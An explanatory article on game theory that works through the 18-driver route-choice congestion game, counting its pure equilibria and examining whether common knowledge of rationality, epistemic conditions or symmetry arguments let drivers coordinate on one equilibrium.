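# Common knowledge of rationality and the choice among equilibria in large congestion games

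## Two roads, eighteen drivers and 18,564 equilibria

In a congestion game, each player chooses one or more resources from a common pool, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Roads are the standard example, since a road slows down as cars join it. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) also mentions packet traffic in computer networks and foraging animals. Every congestion game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player would gain by choosing differently. When the players are alike, there are often many stable outcomes, most of which differ only in which player uses which resource. Game theorists commonly assume that players are rational and know this about one another, but it is disputed whether such players could reason their way to one particular outcome, and what would guide them if they could not.

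### The 18-driver game

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, studied a small case in the laboratory. Eighteen participants, mostly law and economics students at the University of Bonn, each chose between a main road and a side road leading to the same place. The trip took 6 + 2n minutes on the main road and 12 + 3n minutes on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. Participants earned more money for shorter trips and chose without seeing the others' choices.

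Take a morning on which 12 drivers use the main road and 6 use the side road. The main road takes 6 + 2 × 12 = 30 minutes and the side road takes 12 + 3 × 6 = 30 minutes. A main-road driver who moved over would be the seventh car on the side road and would need 33 minutes. A side-road driver who moved over would be the thirteenth car on the main road and would need 32. Nobody gains by switching alone. At any other split somebody does, as a look at the neighbouring ones makes plain (all times in minutes):

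| Drivers on main / side road | Time on main road | Time on side road | Main-road driver, after switching alone | Side-road driver, after switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 8 | 26 | 36 | 39 | 28 |
| 11 / 7 | 28 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| 12 / 6 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 32 |
| 13 / 5 | 32 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| 14 / 4 | 34 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

With n cars on the main road, the side road holds 18 − n cars and takes 66 − 3n minutes. A side-road driver who switches to the main road will need 8 + 2n minutes, which saves time only if n is below 11.6. A main-road driver who switches to the side road will need 69 − 3n minutes, which saves time only if n is above 12.6. The only whole number between those limits is 12, so every equilibrium has 12 cars on the main road.

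The split 12/6 is a *load*, the number of players on each road regardless of who they are. An *assignment* lists which road each player takes. A *pure strategy* is a definite choice, such as "main road", and a *mixed strategy* is a lottery over the choices. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) defines a mixed strategy for road networks as a probability distribution over a player's possible paths, with the players drawing their paths independently. A *best reply* is a choice that is at least as good for the player as any other, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. It is a *pure equilibrium* if all the strategies are pure. Any assignment that puts 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road is a pure equilibrium. The game also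 has mixed equilibria, including one in which all 18 drivers randomize with the same probabilities.

An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the group. At 11/7 the 18 drivers spend a total of 539 minutes on the road, one minute less than at 12/6. But each of the seven drivers on the side road takes 33 minutes and could take 30 by switching roads, so 11/7 is not an equilibrium when drivers minimize their own travel time.

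Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium. Many other games have none. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, whatever the two players show, at least one of them would rather have shown something else. Later writers recast Rosenthal's argument in terms of a "potential", a single quantity that falls whenever a player lowers their own cost by switching. The theorem does not establish how many pure equilibria a game has, or whether players who all move at once could settle on the same one.

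### Counting the equilibria

Selten and colleagues note that any six of the 18 drivers can make up the smaller group in a 12/6 load. There are 18!/(12! × 6!), or 18,564, ways to choose those six, and each resulting assignment is a pure equilibrium.

The same count works for any number of routes. If N drivers are to spread themselves so that n₁ take the first route, n₂ the second and so on, the number of assignments with that load is

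N! / (n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × …).

N drivers can line up in N! orders, with the first n₁ taking route one, the next n₂ taking route two, and so on. Reordering the drivers within one route's block doesn't change who takes which route, so the number of distinct assignments is N!/(n₁! n₂! ⋯). If the drivers share a starting point, a destination and the same costs, any two of them can swap routes without giving anyone a new reason to switch, so all of these assignments are equilibria if any one is.

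The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of drivers. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used an even simpler game, with N drivers and two identical roads, each of which takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n drivers use it. An equal split gives everyone 60 minutes. With 50 drivers, anyone who switched from an equal split would be the 26th car on the other road and take 61.6 minutes, so 25/25 is an equilibrium load, and a check like the one above rules out every other. There are 2 pure equilibria with two drivers, 252 with ten, 184,756 with twenty, and about 126 trillion with 50. Except in very small groups, each further pair of drivers multiplies the count by almost four.

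An odd number of drivers allows two equilibrium loads. Suppose 51 drivers split 26/25. A driver who leaves the busier road makes the other road equally busy, and so arrives at the same time as before. Nobody gains by switching, so 26/25 is an equilibrium load, as is 25/26. The minority game that Kets surveys also has this feature. In it, 2k + 1 players choose between two sides, and in the most common version those on the less popular side receive a payoff of 1 and everyone else receives nothing. An assignment is a pure equilibrium exactly when one side has k players, which gives twice "2k + 1 choose k" equilibria. With three players, six of the eight possible assignments are equilibria.

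More routes raise the number of equilibria further. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) kept the number of drivers at 18 but used a network of twelve road segments, which combine into eight routes of three segments each. Many of the routes share segments, and the cost of each segment rises linearly with its traffic. For instance, the segment from the origin to the first junction on one side costs each driver 7 × 4 + 2 = 30 when four drivers use it. In equilibrium, six of the eight routes are in use, by 3, 1, 2, 2, 8 and 2 drivers, and each driver's whole trip costs 100. The formula gives 18!/(3! × 1! × 2! × 2! × 8! × 2!) = 3,308,104,800 equilibria. Eighteen drivers with eight routes each have about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible assignments, so only about one in 5.4 million is an equilibrium. In the 18-driver game with two roads, the share is about 7 percent (18,564 out of 262,144).

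Mak and colleagues conclude that the players' coordination problem is "essentially unsolvable" without a central authority, even if the players know the equilibrium load in advance. A player who knows that eight drivers should take a certain route still doesn't know whether to be one of them. This conclusion is about reaching a particular equilibrium, and their own groups, which played 50 rounds, did come close to the equilibrium load.

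### What a driver knows about the others

A driver's best road depends on which roads the other drivers take, and the driver has to choose before finding out. The usual terms for describing this situation come from Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. A player's *conjecture* is a probability distribution over the combinations of choices the other players might make. A player is *rational* if their choice maximizes their expected payoff given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

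In the 18-driver game, a full conjecture covers 131,072 possible combinations of road choices by the other 17 drivers. But because travel times rise linearly with traffic, a driver choosing a road needs only m, the expected number of other drivers on the main road. Counting the driver's own car, the expected travel time is 8 + 2m minutes on the main road and 66 − 3m minutes on the side road. These times are equal at m = 11.6, so a rational driver takes the main road if m is lower and the side road if it is higher.

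In a pure equilibrium, by contrast, each main-road driver shares the road with 11 others, and each side-road driver has 12 others on the main road. So if every driver correctly forecasts how many others will take the main road, twelve drivers forecast 11 and six forecast 12. Each driver's choice depends on that difference of one car, and which equilibrium they reach depends on which drivers make which forecast.

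The standard starting point for what drivers can infer about each other's forecasts is *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. This is much stronger than each player knowing it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students have each found out that the instructor will be late, but may each believe that they are the only one who knows. Once a student says it out loud, each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that, and so on. Treatments of common knowledge of rationality normally assume that the rules and payoffs are common knowledge too, so a driver in the 18-driver game can be certain that the other 17 have the same travel-time formulas in mind and are choosing their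 best replies.

A driver can be certain how the others decide without knowing what they decide. Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what all the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best reply to what the others actually do. The players don't need to know anything about each other's knowledge. In the 18-driver game, a driver who knew the other 17 choices would have no difficulty choosing a road, but common knowledge of rationality does not obviously provide that knowledge.

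### Why it is hard to choose

The large number of equilibria is only part of the problem. With two drivers, the identical-roads game has just two equilibria, which differ only in which driver takes which road, and the drivers still have no evident way to choose between them. Each needs 60 minutes if they take different roads and 100 if they take the same one.

One obstacle is that all 18,564 equilibria are equally good, since every driver needs exactly 30 minutes in each of them. If one equilibrium were better for everybody than all the others, players would at least have a candidate to aim for. Economists sometimes rank equilibria by risk instead, asking which choice is safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. Kets finds that neither payoff nor risk singles out a pure equilibrium of the minority game. The same holds in the 18-driver game, because swapping the names of two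 drivers on different roads turns one equilibrium into another without changing any travel time in the table. A criterion based only on payoffs therefore cannot rank one above the other.

The equal travel times make the 18-driver game a purer coordination problem than the minority game. Each equilibrium of the minority game has winners and losers, so a player has a reason to hold out for the winning side. In any equilibrium of the 18-driver game, both roads take 30 minutes, so no driver cares which one they take and there is nothing to bargain over. The drivers only need to agree, without speaking, on who takes which road.

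The other obstacle is that an equilibrium requires different drivers to do different things, whereas in the textbook coordination problem, choosing a side of the road to drive on, everyone needs to make the same choice. Driving on a given side is also a standard example of a social convention; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites driving on the right in the United States. The philosopher David Lewis, author of *Convention* (1969), analysed such cases with a game. In its simplest form, set out in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

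Rationality alone does not settle the matching game either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a couple who have lost each other in a department store must each choose a floor to search. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her. This regress has no natural end. Drivers face the same kind of regress when they wonder which of 18,564 assignments the others have in mind.

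A shared expectation has a different effect in the route game than in the choice of which side of the road to drive on. If everybody expects everybody else to keep right, each driver has a reason to keep right, and the expectation comes true. Now suppose all 18 drivers expect the other 17 to take the side road. Each expects 66 minutes on the side road and 8 on the main road, and so takes the main road. All 18 arrive after 42 minutes, when a single car on the side road would have needed 15. Their shared belief turned out false because they all acted rationally on it. Kets calls the task in such games having to "coordinate to differentiate", and argues that it looks harder than coordinating on the same action because any common expectation undermines itself. Selten and colleagues make the same distinction between their route-choice game and the coordination games that experimenters had usually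 studied, in which everybody must settle on the same pure strategy.

Every driver can follow the instruction "keep right" at once with a good result. In the 18-driver game, an instruction that simply names a road would fail because it would send all 18 cars the same way. An instruction that was certain to produce an equilibrium would have to treat drivers differently, which requires some way to tell them apart. The rules of the game don't provide one, because they describe all 18 drivers identically.

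### The question

Suppose the drivers in a congestion game choose once, simultaneously, without having talked beforehand. Only the rules and the drivers' rationality are common knowledge. Is this information enough for every driver to work out which equilibrium assignment everyone will follow? In the 18-driver game, this would require a line of reasoning that leads twelve particular drivers to choose the main road and the other six to choose the side road.

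Reaching only the equilibrium load would be a much weaker achievement. Eighteen drivers might split 12/6 on a given morning by accident, and Aumann and Brandenburger allow that players can "blunder" into an equilibrium while knowing very little. Lewis refused to count a lucky match as a convention. An observer counting cars would see 12 and 6 whether the drivers had all foreseen the assignment or had each guessed. The load may be all that matters to anyone who cares about traffic, because it determines every travel time. But the load alone does not show which drivers took which road, or whether any driver knew what another would do.

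The restriction to a single choice without communication matters just as much. Kets concludes that players of the minority game who cannot communicate before play do not have enough information to bring about a pure equilibrium. Drivers who meet every morning may acquire some of that information. They can remember yesterday's travel times and keep to a road that worked well or leave one that did not, and two drivers with different histories are no longer in the same position. Most laboratory work studies repeated play of this kind. Selten and colleagues, for example, ran their game for 200 rounds. Only the first round of such a session resembles the one-time problem, and in the computer experiments of Ezaki and colleagues not even the first round does, because a random draw assigned each agent its first road.

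## The view that common knowledge of rationality leaves every choice open

The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how far common knowledge of rationality restricts what players will do. In the 18-driver game it does not restrict them at all. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what the players' rationality and information imply about the outcome of a game. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, started from the premises that players treat the choices of others as uncertain events and assign probabilities to them, and that it is common knowledge that every player maximizes expected payoff given those probabilities.

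These premises rule out some conjectures, because a player who knows that another player is rational cannot expect them to make a choice that no conjecture would justify. A choice is *rationalizable* if a player can justify it with a conjecture that gives weight only to choices the others could justify in the same way, and so on without end. Bernheim argues that a rational player will make only rationalizable choices, and that rationality alone gives no reason to reject any of them.

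The rationalizable choices are those that survive repeated deletion. The first round deletes each player's choices that are not a best reply to any conjecture about the others. Each later round deletes those that are not a best reply to any conjecture about the others' remaining choices, and the process stops when a round deletes nothing. Each round requires one more layer of knowledge. The first requires only that the player is rational, the second that the player knows the others are rational, and the third that the player knows the others know this about their own opponents. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, credit Tan and Werlang, and Bernheim in a later paper, with formal proofs that rationalizability and common knowledge of rationality are equivalent.

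### Deletion in the 18-driver game

Given the travel times, the main road is the best reply for a driver who expects at most 11 others on it, and the side road is the best reply for one who expects 12 or more. Each road is a best reply to some conjecture, so the first round deletes neither. The second round starts with the same two roads, so it deletes neither as well.

Both roads therefore survive for all 18 drivers. Each driver's own conjecture is enough to justify that driver's choice, so the surviving choices can occur in any combination. All 262,144 assignments, including the one with everyone on the side road, are consistent with common knowledge of rationality, but only about 7 percent of them are pure equilibria.

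Plausible conjectures can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose each driver is certain that all 18 will follow one particular equilibrium, but the drivers have different equilibria in mind. Each driver takes the main road in 12,376 of the equilibria and the side road in the other 6,188. If every driver expects an equilibrium with themselves among the six on the side road, all 18 take that road, and each needs 66 minutes instead of 30. Every driver is rational, believes the others are rational, and expects an equilibrium. Bernheim raises the same possibility for a game with three players and two equilibria. One player may think that the second expects one equilibrium and the third expects the other, and may then make a choice that belongs to neither.

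Common knowledge of rationality therefore does not limit the drivers to the equilibrium assignments. The gap between the rationalizable assignments and the equilibria is wider in the eight-route network of Mak, Gisches and Rapoport. Any choice that a player makes in some equilibrium is rationalizable, and since the 18 drivers are alike, each of the six routes in use is taken by each driver in some equilibrium. At least 6¹⁸ assignments, about 100 trillion, are therefore rationalizable, and at most one in 30,700 of them is among the 3.3 billion equilibria.

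One might object that rationalizability is too weak a test, and an example from Bernheim supports the objection. Two players each name a positive integer, and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, yet every positive integer is rationalizable, because a player could name 50 in the belief that the opponent will name 51, expecting the player to name 52, and so on. Bernheim would require players to allow for a small chance that others will make any choice by mistake, which leaves only the number 1. This requirement changes nothing for the 18 drivers, because a driver who expects nearly everybody else to take the main road prefers the side road by a wide margin, and a small chance of mistakes does not reverse that preference.

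### A network in which reasoning is enough

In some congestion games, rational players can work out what to choose. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) describes a network in which 18 drivers travel from O to D through junction A, junction B or both. On the stretches from O to A and from B to D, each driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers on that stretch. The stretches from A to D and from O to B each cost a flat 210. A free link leads from A to B, so a driver can choose O–A–D, O–B–D or the through route O–A–B–D.

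A driver at A can go straight to D at a cost of 210, or cross to B at no cost and take the road from B to D, which costs 10 times the number of drivers on it. With 18 drivers, that road costs at most 180, so the through route O–A–B–D beats O–A–D by at least 30. It also beats O–B–D by at least 30, because reaching B through A costs at most 180, compared with 210 directly. Economists call such a choice *strictly dominant*, meaning that it is better than every alternative whatever the others do. The first round of deletion removes the other two routes, and all 18 drivers take the through route at a cost of 180 + 0 + 180 = 360 each.

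A driver can reach this conclusion from the cost formulas and the number of drivers alone, without guessing what the others will do or knowing that they are rational. The number matters because with 22 drivers a shared stretch could cost 220, and the through route would no longer be better in every case.

Without the free link, two routes remain, and in equilibrium nine drivers take each, at a cost of 90 + 210 = 300. A driver who switched would be the tenth on the other route, where the cost would be 310. There are 48,620 ways to choose the nine who go through A. A driver should go through A if they expect at most eight others to do so, and through B if they expect nine or more, so both routes survive deletion.

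| Game with 18 drivers | Choices left to each driver | Assignments left | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road and side road | 2 | 262,144 | 18,564 |
| Braess network without the free link | 2 | 262,144 | 48,620 |
| Braess network with the free link | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone is better off by 60 once the link is removed. This is the Braess paradox, named after the mathematician who described it in 1968. The drivers can work out what to do only in the network with the link, where they end up worse off.

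A free link does not always have this effect. Gisches and Rapoport also designed a larger network with four routes and added two free links to it. In equilibrium all 18 drivers move to the two routes that the links create, six to one and twelve to the other, and each driver's cost rises from 190 to 240. No route is dominant, since one of the shared stretches could cost as much as 20 × 18 = 360 and the flat-rate alternative costs only 130. That leaves 18,564 ways to choose the six, as in the 18-driver game.

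Reasoning settles a game when deletion leaves each player with a single choice. This happens most simply through dominance, but it can also happen gradually, as one of Bernheim's examples shows. Several firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm alone in the market would produce 60, and no firm ever has reason to produce more. With two firms, each can infer that the other will produce at most 60, so the lowest sensible output is 30. If the rival produces at least 30, the highest sensible output is 45. Each step halves the remaining range, which narrows toward the equilibrium output of 40.

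With three firms, every output from 0 to 60 survives, because two rivals might produce 60 each, and the best reply to that is to produce nothing. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 30, so deletion can leave other choices open even when the equilibrium is unique. Bernheim proves that the rationalizable choices are unique if best replies always move by less than the forecasts behind them, and by a good deal less when there are many players. The 18-driver game is far from meeting this condition. If the forecast changes from "everybody on the main road" to "everybody on the side road", every driver's best reply switches roads too. Drivers with strong enough tastes for one road would respond less to forecasts, but in this game the drivers are alike and care only about time.

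### Knowing what the others think

If rationality does not lead players to an equilibrium, those who reach one by reasoning must rely on something else. Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the weakest conditions sufficient for equilibrium. They showed, without assuming common knowledge, that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture.

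The identical-roads game with two drivers shows how the proof works. The drivers, Ann and Bob, each want the road that the other does not take. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will probably take the south road. Her best reply is the north road. Bob knows what she thinks and knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will take the north road, and he takes the south road. Ann knows that he is certain of this, so she becomes certain that he will take the south road. If either driver thinks the other is even slightly more likely to take one road, their conjectures must match one of the two pure equilibria. Otherwise, each thinks the other is equally likely to take either road, which corresponds to the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

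This example shows two limits of the theorem. First, the theorem allows three pairs of conjectures and gives no reason to expect one over the others. Second, the equilibrium is in the drivers' beliefs, because Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as other people's uncertainty about a player. When each driver thinks the other is equally likely to take either road, each still takes a definite road, and they may well take the same one.

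The conditions are stricter for three or more players. Everyone must again know the payoffs and that all players are rational. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. All players then expect the same of any given player, and those shared expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

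One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why ordinary knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if the coins match while Colin wins if they differ. Matt, the third player, chooses between an option that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and a sure 2. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the risky option is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the sure 2. But Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case in which Matt thinks each coin, taken separately, is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet thinks a match is 75 percent likely. The risky option is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players know one another's conjectures, have a common prior and commonly know that they are rational, yet their expectations are not in equilibrium. The 18 drivers would not face this problem, because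 their travel times depend only on the expected number of cars, but they would still have to agree on what to expect of each driver.

These theorems depend mainly on knowledge of conjectures. In a pure equilibrium of the 18-driver game, each driver who forecasts correctly is certain of the other 17 choices. If those conjectures are common knowledge, so is the assignment. The theorem therefore assumes that the drivers already have the information they were looking for, and it cannot explain how they got it. It also does not favour any equilibrium, because Aumann and Brandenburger show that one can describe beliefs that satisfy their conditions for every equilibrium of a game, including all 18,564 in this one. They present their framework as a way to describe what players do and believe, without explaining why.

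Aumann and Brandenburger consider how one person might come to know another's conjecture. In their example, a car buyer knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and can work out from these what the salesman expects. Aumann and Brandenburger do not want to make too much of this example, and it depends on a record of how similar people behaved in the past. Eighteen drivers who choose once have no such record. A prior agreement could also supply the knowledge, and Bernheim thinks that players who had agreed on an equilibrium would normally keep to it, but the drivers have not talked to each other.

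Common knowledge of rationality does not determine which equilibrium the drivers expect or which road each one takes. On one morning, all 18 drivers expect the same equilibrium, in which Ann takes the main road and Bob takes the side road. On another, they all expect an equilibrium that is the same except that Ann and Bob swap roads. Rationality and the travel-time formulas are common knowledge on both mornings. Whatever follows from these facts alone must be true on both mornings, so neither "Ann takes the main road" nor "the others expect Ann to take the main road" follows from them.

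### Could fully rational drivers deduce the conjectures?

A defender of equilibrium may reply that this sets the standard of rationality too low, and that a fully rational driver would also work out what to believe. John Nash argued along these lines in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Suppose there is a correct theory of rational play that assigns one choice to each player, and that every player knows it. Each player can then use the theory to predict what the others will do. If the choice it assigned to some player were not a best reply to the others' choices, that player would choose differently, and the theory would be wrong. The assigned choices must therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

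The argument is valid, but it needs the premise that the theory recommends exactly one choice to each player, and Nash listed uniqueness among his assumptions. In the 18-driver game, such a theory would have to recommend different roads to drivers whom the rules describe identically. It could instead recommend the same lottery to everyone, but that is a different proposal with its own difficulties. Or it could accept all 18,564 pure equilibria as rational, but a driver would then learn only that the main road is right in some equilibria and the side road in others. A proof that assumes a single recommendation cannot settle the question at issue, which is whether rationality singles out one assignment.

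Bernheim would object even to a rule that always picked out one equilibrium. He argues that such a rule would be a hypothesis about psychology and would matter in practice only if people already recognized it. He quotes an older remark by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa that departing from an equilibrium can be perfectly rational for a player whose opponent might depart from it too. Similarly, a driver has reason to follow the recommended assignment only if they expect the others to follow it.

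Hu and Kaneko (2026) defend Nash's approach for two-player games in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*. They object to rationalizability because it lets a player pick any one of the defensible forecasts about the other without a reason. In their view, a player who respects the other as an independent decision-maker should choose something that is best against *every* choice the other might reasonably make, where the other's reasonable choices have to pass the same test. This stricter standard gives definite answers in some games where rationalizability does not. In one of their examples, each player has three choices, all of them rationalizable, but there is only one equilibrium, and players who adopt the stricter standard can deduce it.

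The standard works if a game has one equilibrium, or if its equilibria are *interchangeable*, which means that the players still end up in an equilibrium when each follows a different one. Ann and Bob's game meets neither condition. "Ann north, Bob south" and "Ann south, Bob north" are both equilibria, but if Ann and Bob each follow a different one, they take the same road. Hu and Kaneko conclude that players have difficulty reaching a decision in such games, and that they need something further, such as a social norm, to single out one equilibrium. They represent it formally as an extra item in each player's beliefs, called an "identifier".

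Neither Hu and Kaneko's account nor Bernheim's gives an answer for Ann and Bob. The two accounts do disagree about other games. In the three-by-three example, Hu and Kaneko think players can reason their way to the equilibrium, while on Bernheim's account every choice remains open.

### Doubts about the assumptions

Later writers have questioned whether players could satisfy conditions such as Aumann and Brandenburger's, and have especially doubted the common prior. To assume a common prior, one has to imagine an earlier stage at which all the players had the same information and the same probabilities, including probabilities for what each of them would eventually do. It is hard to say what that stage would be for 18 strangers who choose a road once. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, argue that the usual reasons for assuming that players share a model of their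 situation do not justify assuming that they have a prior at all. They end their review dissatisfied with attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, prefers rationalizable choices to equilibria partly because they require less common knowledge.

Even with a common prior, the drivers would not know which choice to make. Aumann showed in 1987 that if players with a common prior are rational in every possible situation, their behaviour as a whole forms a correlated equilibrium, a lottery over assignments that gives each player a signal always worth following. Each of the 18,564 pure equilibria is such a lottery, with one assignment certain to be drawn.

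Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, observes that nobody has explained how players arrive at a common prior before they play. He tries to do without one by assuming that players know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will be correct, but he proves that these assumptions contradict each other in some games. In one of his examples, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each knows that the other will correctly predict their choice, so each should go to their own favourite place and expect the other to be there. They then miss each other, which contradicts the assumption that their beliefs are correct.

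How much this theorem proves is open to question, because it has each player suppose that the other's forecast would be correct whatever the player did. Dekel and Gul trace several older paradoxes to a similar mistake: a player considers a different choice but assumes that other people's predictions would change with it. If they are right, Ismail's contradiction may come from the way he defines rationality. The contradiction also doesn't arise for Ann and Bob, who need 60 minutes in either equilibrium and so have no favourite to insist on. Ismail's observation that the origin of the common prior is unexplained doesn't depend on the theorem, and it applies to Ann and Bob too.

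Common knowledge of rationality is a strong assumption. Zambrano (2007), in *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability*, calls common knowledge untenable in many situations and shows that players can make rationalizable choices without it. For instance, it is enough that they know the game, know that the others are rational, and know roughly which choices the others consider possible. He adds that knowledge of other people's actions and conjectures is also hard to justify. These doubts weaken the case that players will reason their way to an equilibrium, but they do not affect the argument that all 262,144 assignments remain possible. The first round of deletion relies only on each driver's own rationality and removes neither road, so every later round starts from the same position.

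## The view that rational players must all randomize alike

Deletion rules out neither road for any driver, but a theory of rational play might still select one equilibrium on other grounds. Each of the 18,564 pure equilibria puts a specific set of twelve drivers on the main road, and the rules give no reason to choose those twelve over any others. The game also has an equilibrium in which all 18 drivers take the main road with the same probability. Because this equilibrium treats every driver alike, on one view it is the only one that fully rational drivers could expect of one another.

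### The argument from symmetry

The argument has six steps:

1. The drivers are interchangeable. Any two of them could swap places without changing the choices or travel times in the game.
2. A theory of rational play may use only the structure of the game, meaning the players, their choices and their payoffs.
3. The theory must therefore give every driver the same advice.
4. The advice must be self-enforcing, so that a driver who expects the others to follow it has no reason to do anything else.
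5. Advice that names a road fails this test, because it sends all 18 drivers the same way and each of them would then be much faster on the other road.
6. The advice must therefore be a lottery, the same one for everybody, and only one lottery is self-enforcing.

Steps 2 and 4 resemble the starting points of Harsanyi and Selten's theory in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which proposed criteria that pick out a single equilibrium as the solution of any game without binding agreements. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces their theory to three postulates: it must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, the recommendations must be self-enforcing, and the theory must apply to every game whatever its context. Harsanyi and Selten called the last of these "endogenous expectations", because the players' expectations of each other must come from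 the mathematical structure of the game alone. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution.

Such a solution always exists. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a symmetry as a relabelling of players and choices that leaves all payoffs unchanged. An equilibrium respects a symmetry if any two choices it swaps have the same probability. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. In the 18-driver game, a relabelling can swap drivers but not roads, because the roads have different travel times. All drivers must then use the same lottery, but it can favour one road. In the identical-roads game, a relabelling can also swap the roads, so each road must have a probability of one half.

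Symmetry leads to a lottery only if we also postulate that the theory recommends exactly one strategy to each player. The advice "either road is acceptable" also treats all drivers alike, and it follows from rationalizability. Someone content with that advice can accept the first three steps and reject the sixth.

### Advice that ignores names

Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, make the third step precise for a simple class of games, in which all the players win together or lose together. They define a *protocol* as a rule that lists, for every such game and every player's position in it, the choices that the player may make. Two choices are *structurally equivalent* if renaming the players and the choices can put one choice in the place of the other without changing the game. A *structural protocol* does not depend on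 names, so it must permit both of two equivalent choices or neither.

Ann and Bob's game on identical roads fits this framework if 60 minutes counts as a win and 100 minutes as a loss. They win if Ann goes north and Bob south, or the other way round. Exchanging the names of the two roads for both drivers leaves the game unchanged, so north and south are equivalent for Ann, and likewise for Bob. A structural protocol must therefore let each driver take either road. They may end up on the same road, so no structural protocol guarantees a win. Goranko and colleagues think this is probably the simplest nontrivial game structure that such protocols cannot solve.

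Their general theorem states that no structural protocol guarantees a win in a game where every winning combination can be turned into a losing one by replacing some of its choices with equivalent ones. This holds even if the players have agreed on a protocol beforehand, provided that the agreement doesn't rely on names.

In a win-lose version of the 18-driver game, all the drivers win if they split exactly 12/6 and lose otherwise. Taking the main road is equivalent for any two drivers, and so is taking the side road. Every winning combination includes both roads, so a structural protocol that permits a winning combination must permit every driver to take either road. It then also permits all 18 drivers to take the main road. By the theorem, therefore, no advice that ignores names can guarantee a 12/6 split.

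This version leaves out much of the original game. It treats 13/5 as no better than 18/0, and it gives all drivers the same payoff, although at 10/8 those on the main road need 26 minutes and those on the side road 36. Goranko and colleagues also consider only whether players can be sure of winning. They postpone lotteries and games in which players need to act differently from one another. Their theorem supports the claim that no definite advice will work, but it does not show that rational drivers must randomize, let alone with what probability. They also conclude that it is very hard to separate principles of pure rationality from conventions, which makes step 2 less secure than it looks.

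In some games, reasoning from symmetry helps players to coordinate. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each name a colour. Each receives 12 points if both say yellow, both say blue or both say green, 10 if both say red, and nothing if their colours differ. Since nothing distinguishes yellow, blue and green, players who try for 12 points can only pick among the three at random. They match a third of the time, for an average of 4 points. Red is the only colour without an equivalent, so both can name it and be sure of 10. This works because the players want to match. In the 18-driver game, the two roads can already be told apart, and an argument that led one driver to a road would lead all 18 there.

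### The lottery and its cost

Suppose that every driver takes the main road with probability p. Each driver then expects 17p others on it, and can expect the following travel times:

- main road: 8 + 2 × 17p = 8 + 34p minutes
- side road: 66 − 3 × 17p = 66 − 51p minutes

The two are equal when 85p = 58, so p = 58/85, or about 0.682, which Selten and colleagues also give. If p were higher, every driver would prefer the side road, and if it were lower, the main road, so no other shared lottery is an equilibrium. At 58/85, a driver expects 11.6 others on the main road and a trip of 31.2 minutes on either road.

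Trips take 30 minutes in every pure equilibrium, so the lottery adds an average of 1.2 minutes per driver, because independent lotteries often put too many cars on one road. The chance that exactly twelve drivers take the main road is 18,564 × (58/85)¹² × (27/85)⁶, or about 19 percent. Thirteen cars are almost as likely as twelve, and on about 46 percent of mornings the number of cars on the main road differs from twelve by at least two.

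Most of this extra travel time comes from everyone using the same lottery, rather than from requiring that lottery to be an equilibrium. If everyone uses probability p, the average trip takes 85p² − 109p + 66 minutes, which is still 31.06 minutes at its lowest, when p ≈ 0.641. Rational drivers could not keep to that lottery anyway, because the main road would be 3.5 minutes faster than the side road and everyone would want to take it.

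Randomizing adds less time per driver as the group grows. In the identical-roads game with N drivers, the average trip takes 60 + 40/N minutes if everyone uses an even lottery. That is 80 minutes for Ann and Bob and 60.8 for a group of 50, compared with 60 for either group in a pure equilibrium. The chance of an exactly even split also falls, from 50 percent with two drivers to about 11 percent with 50.

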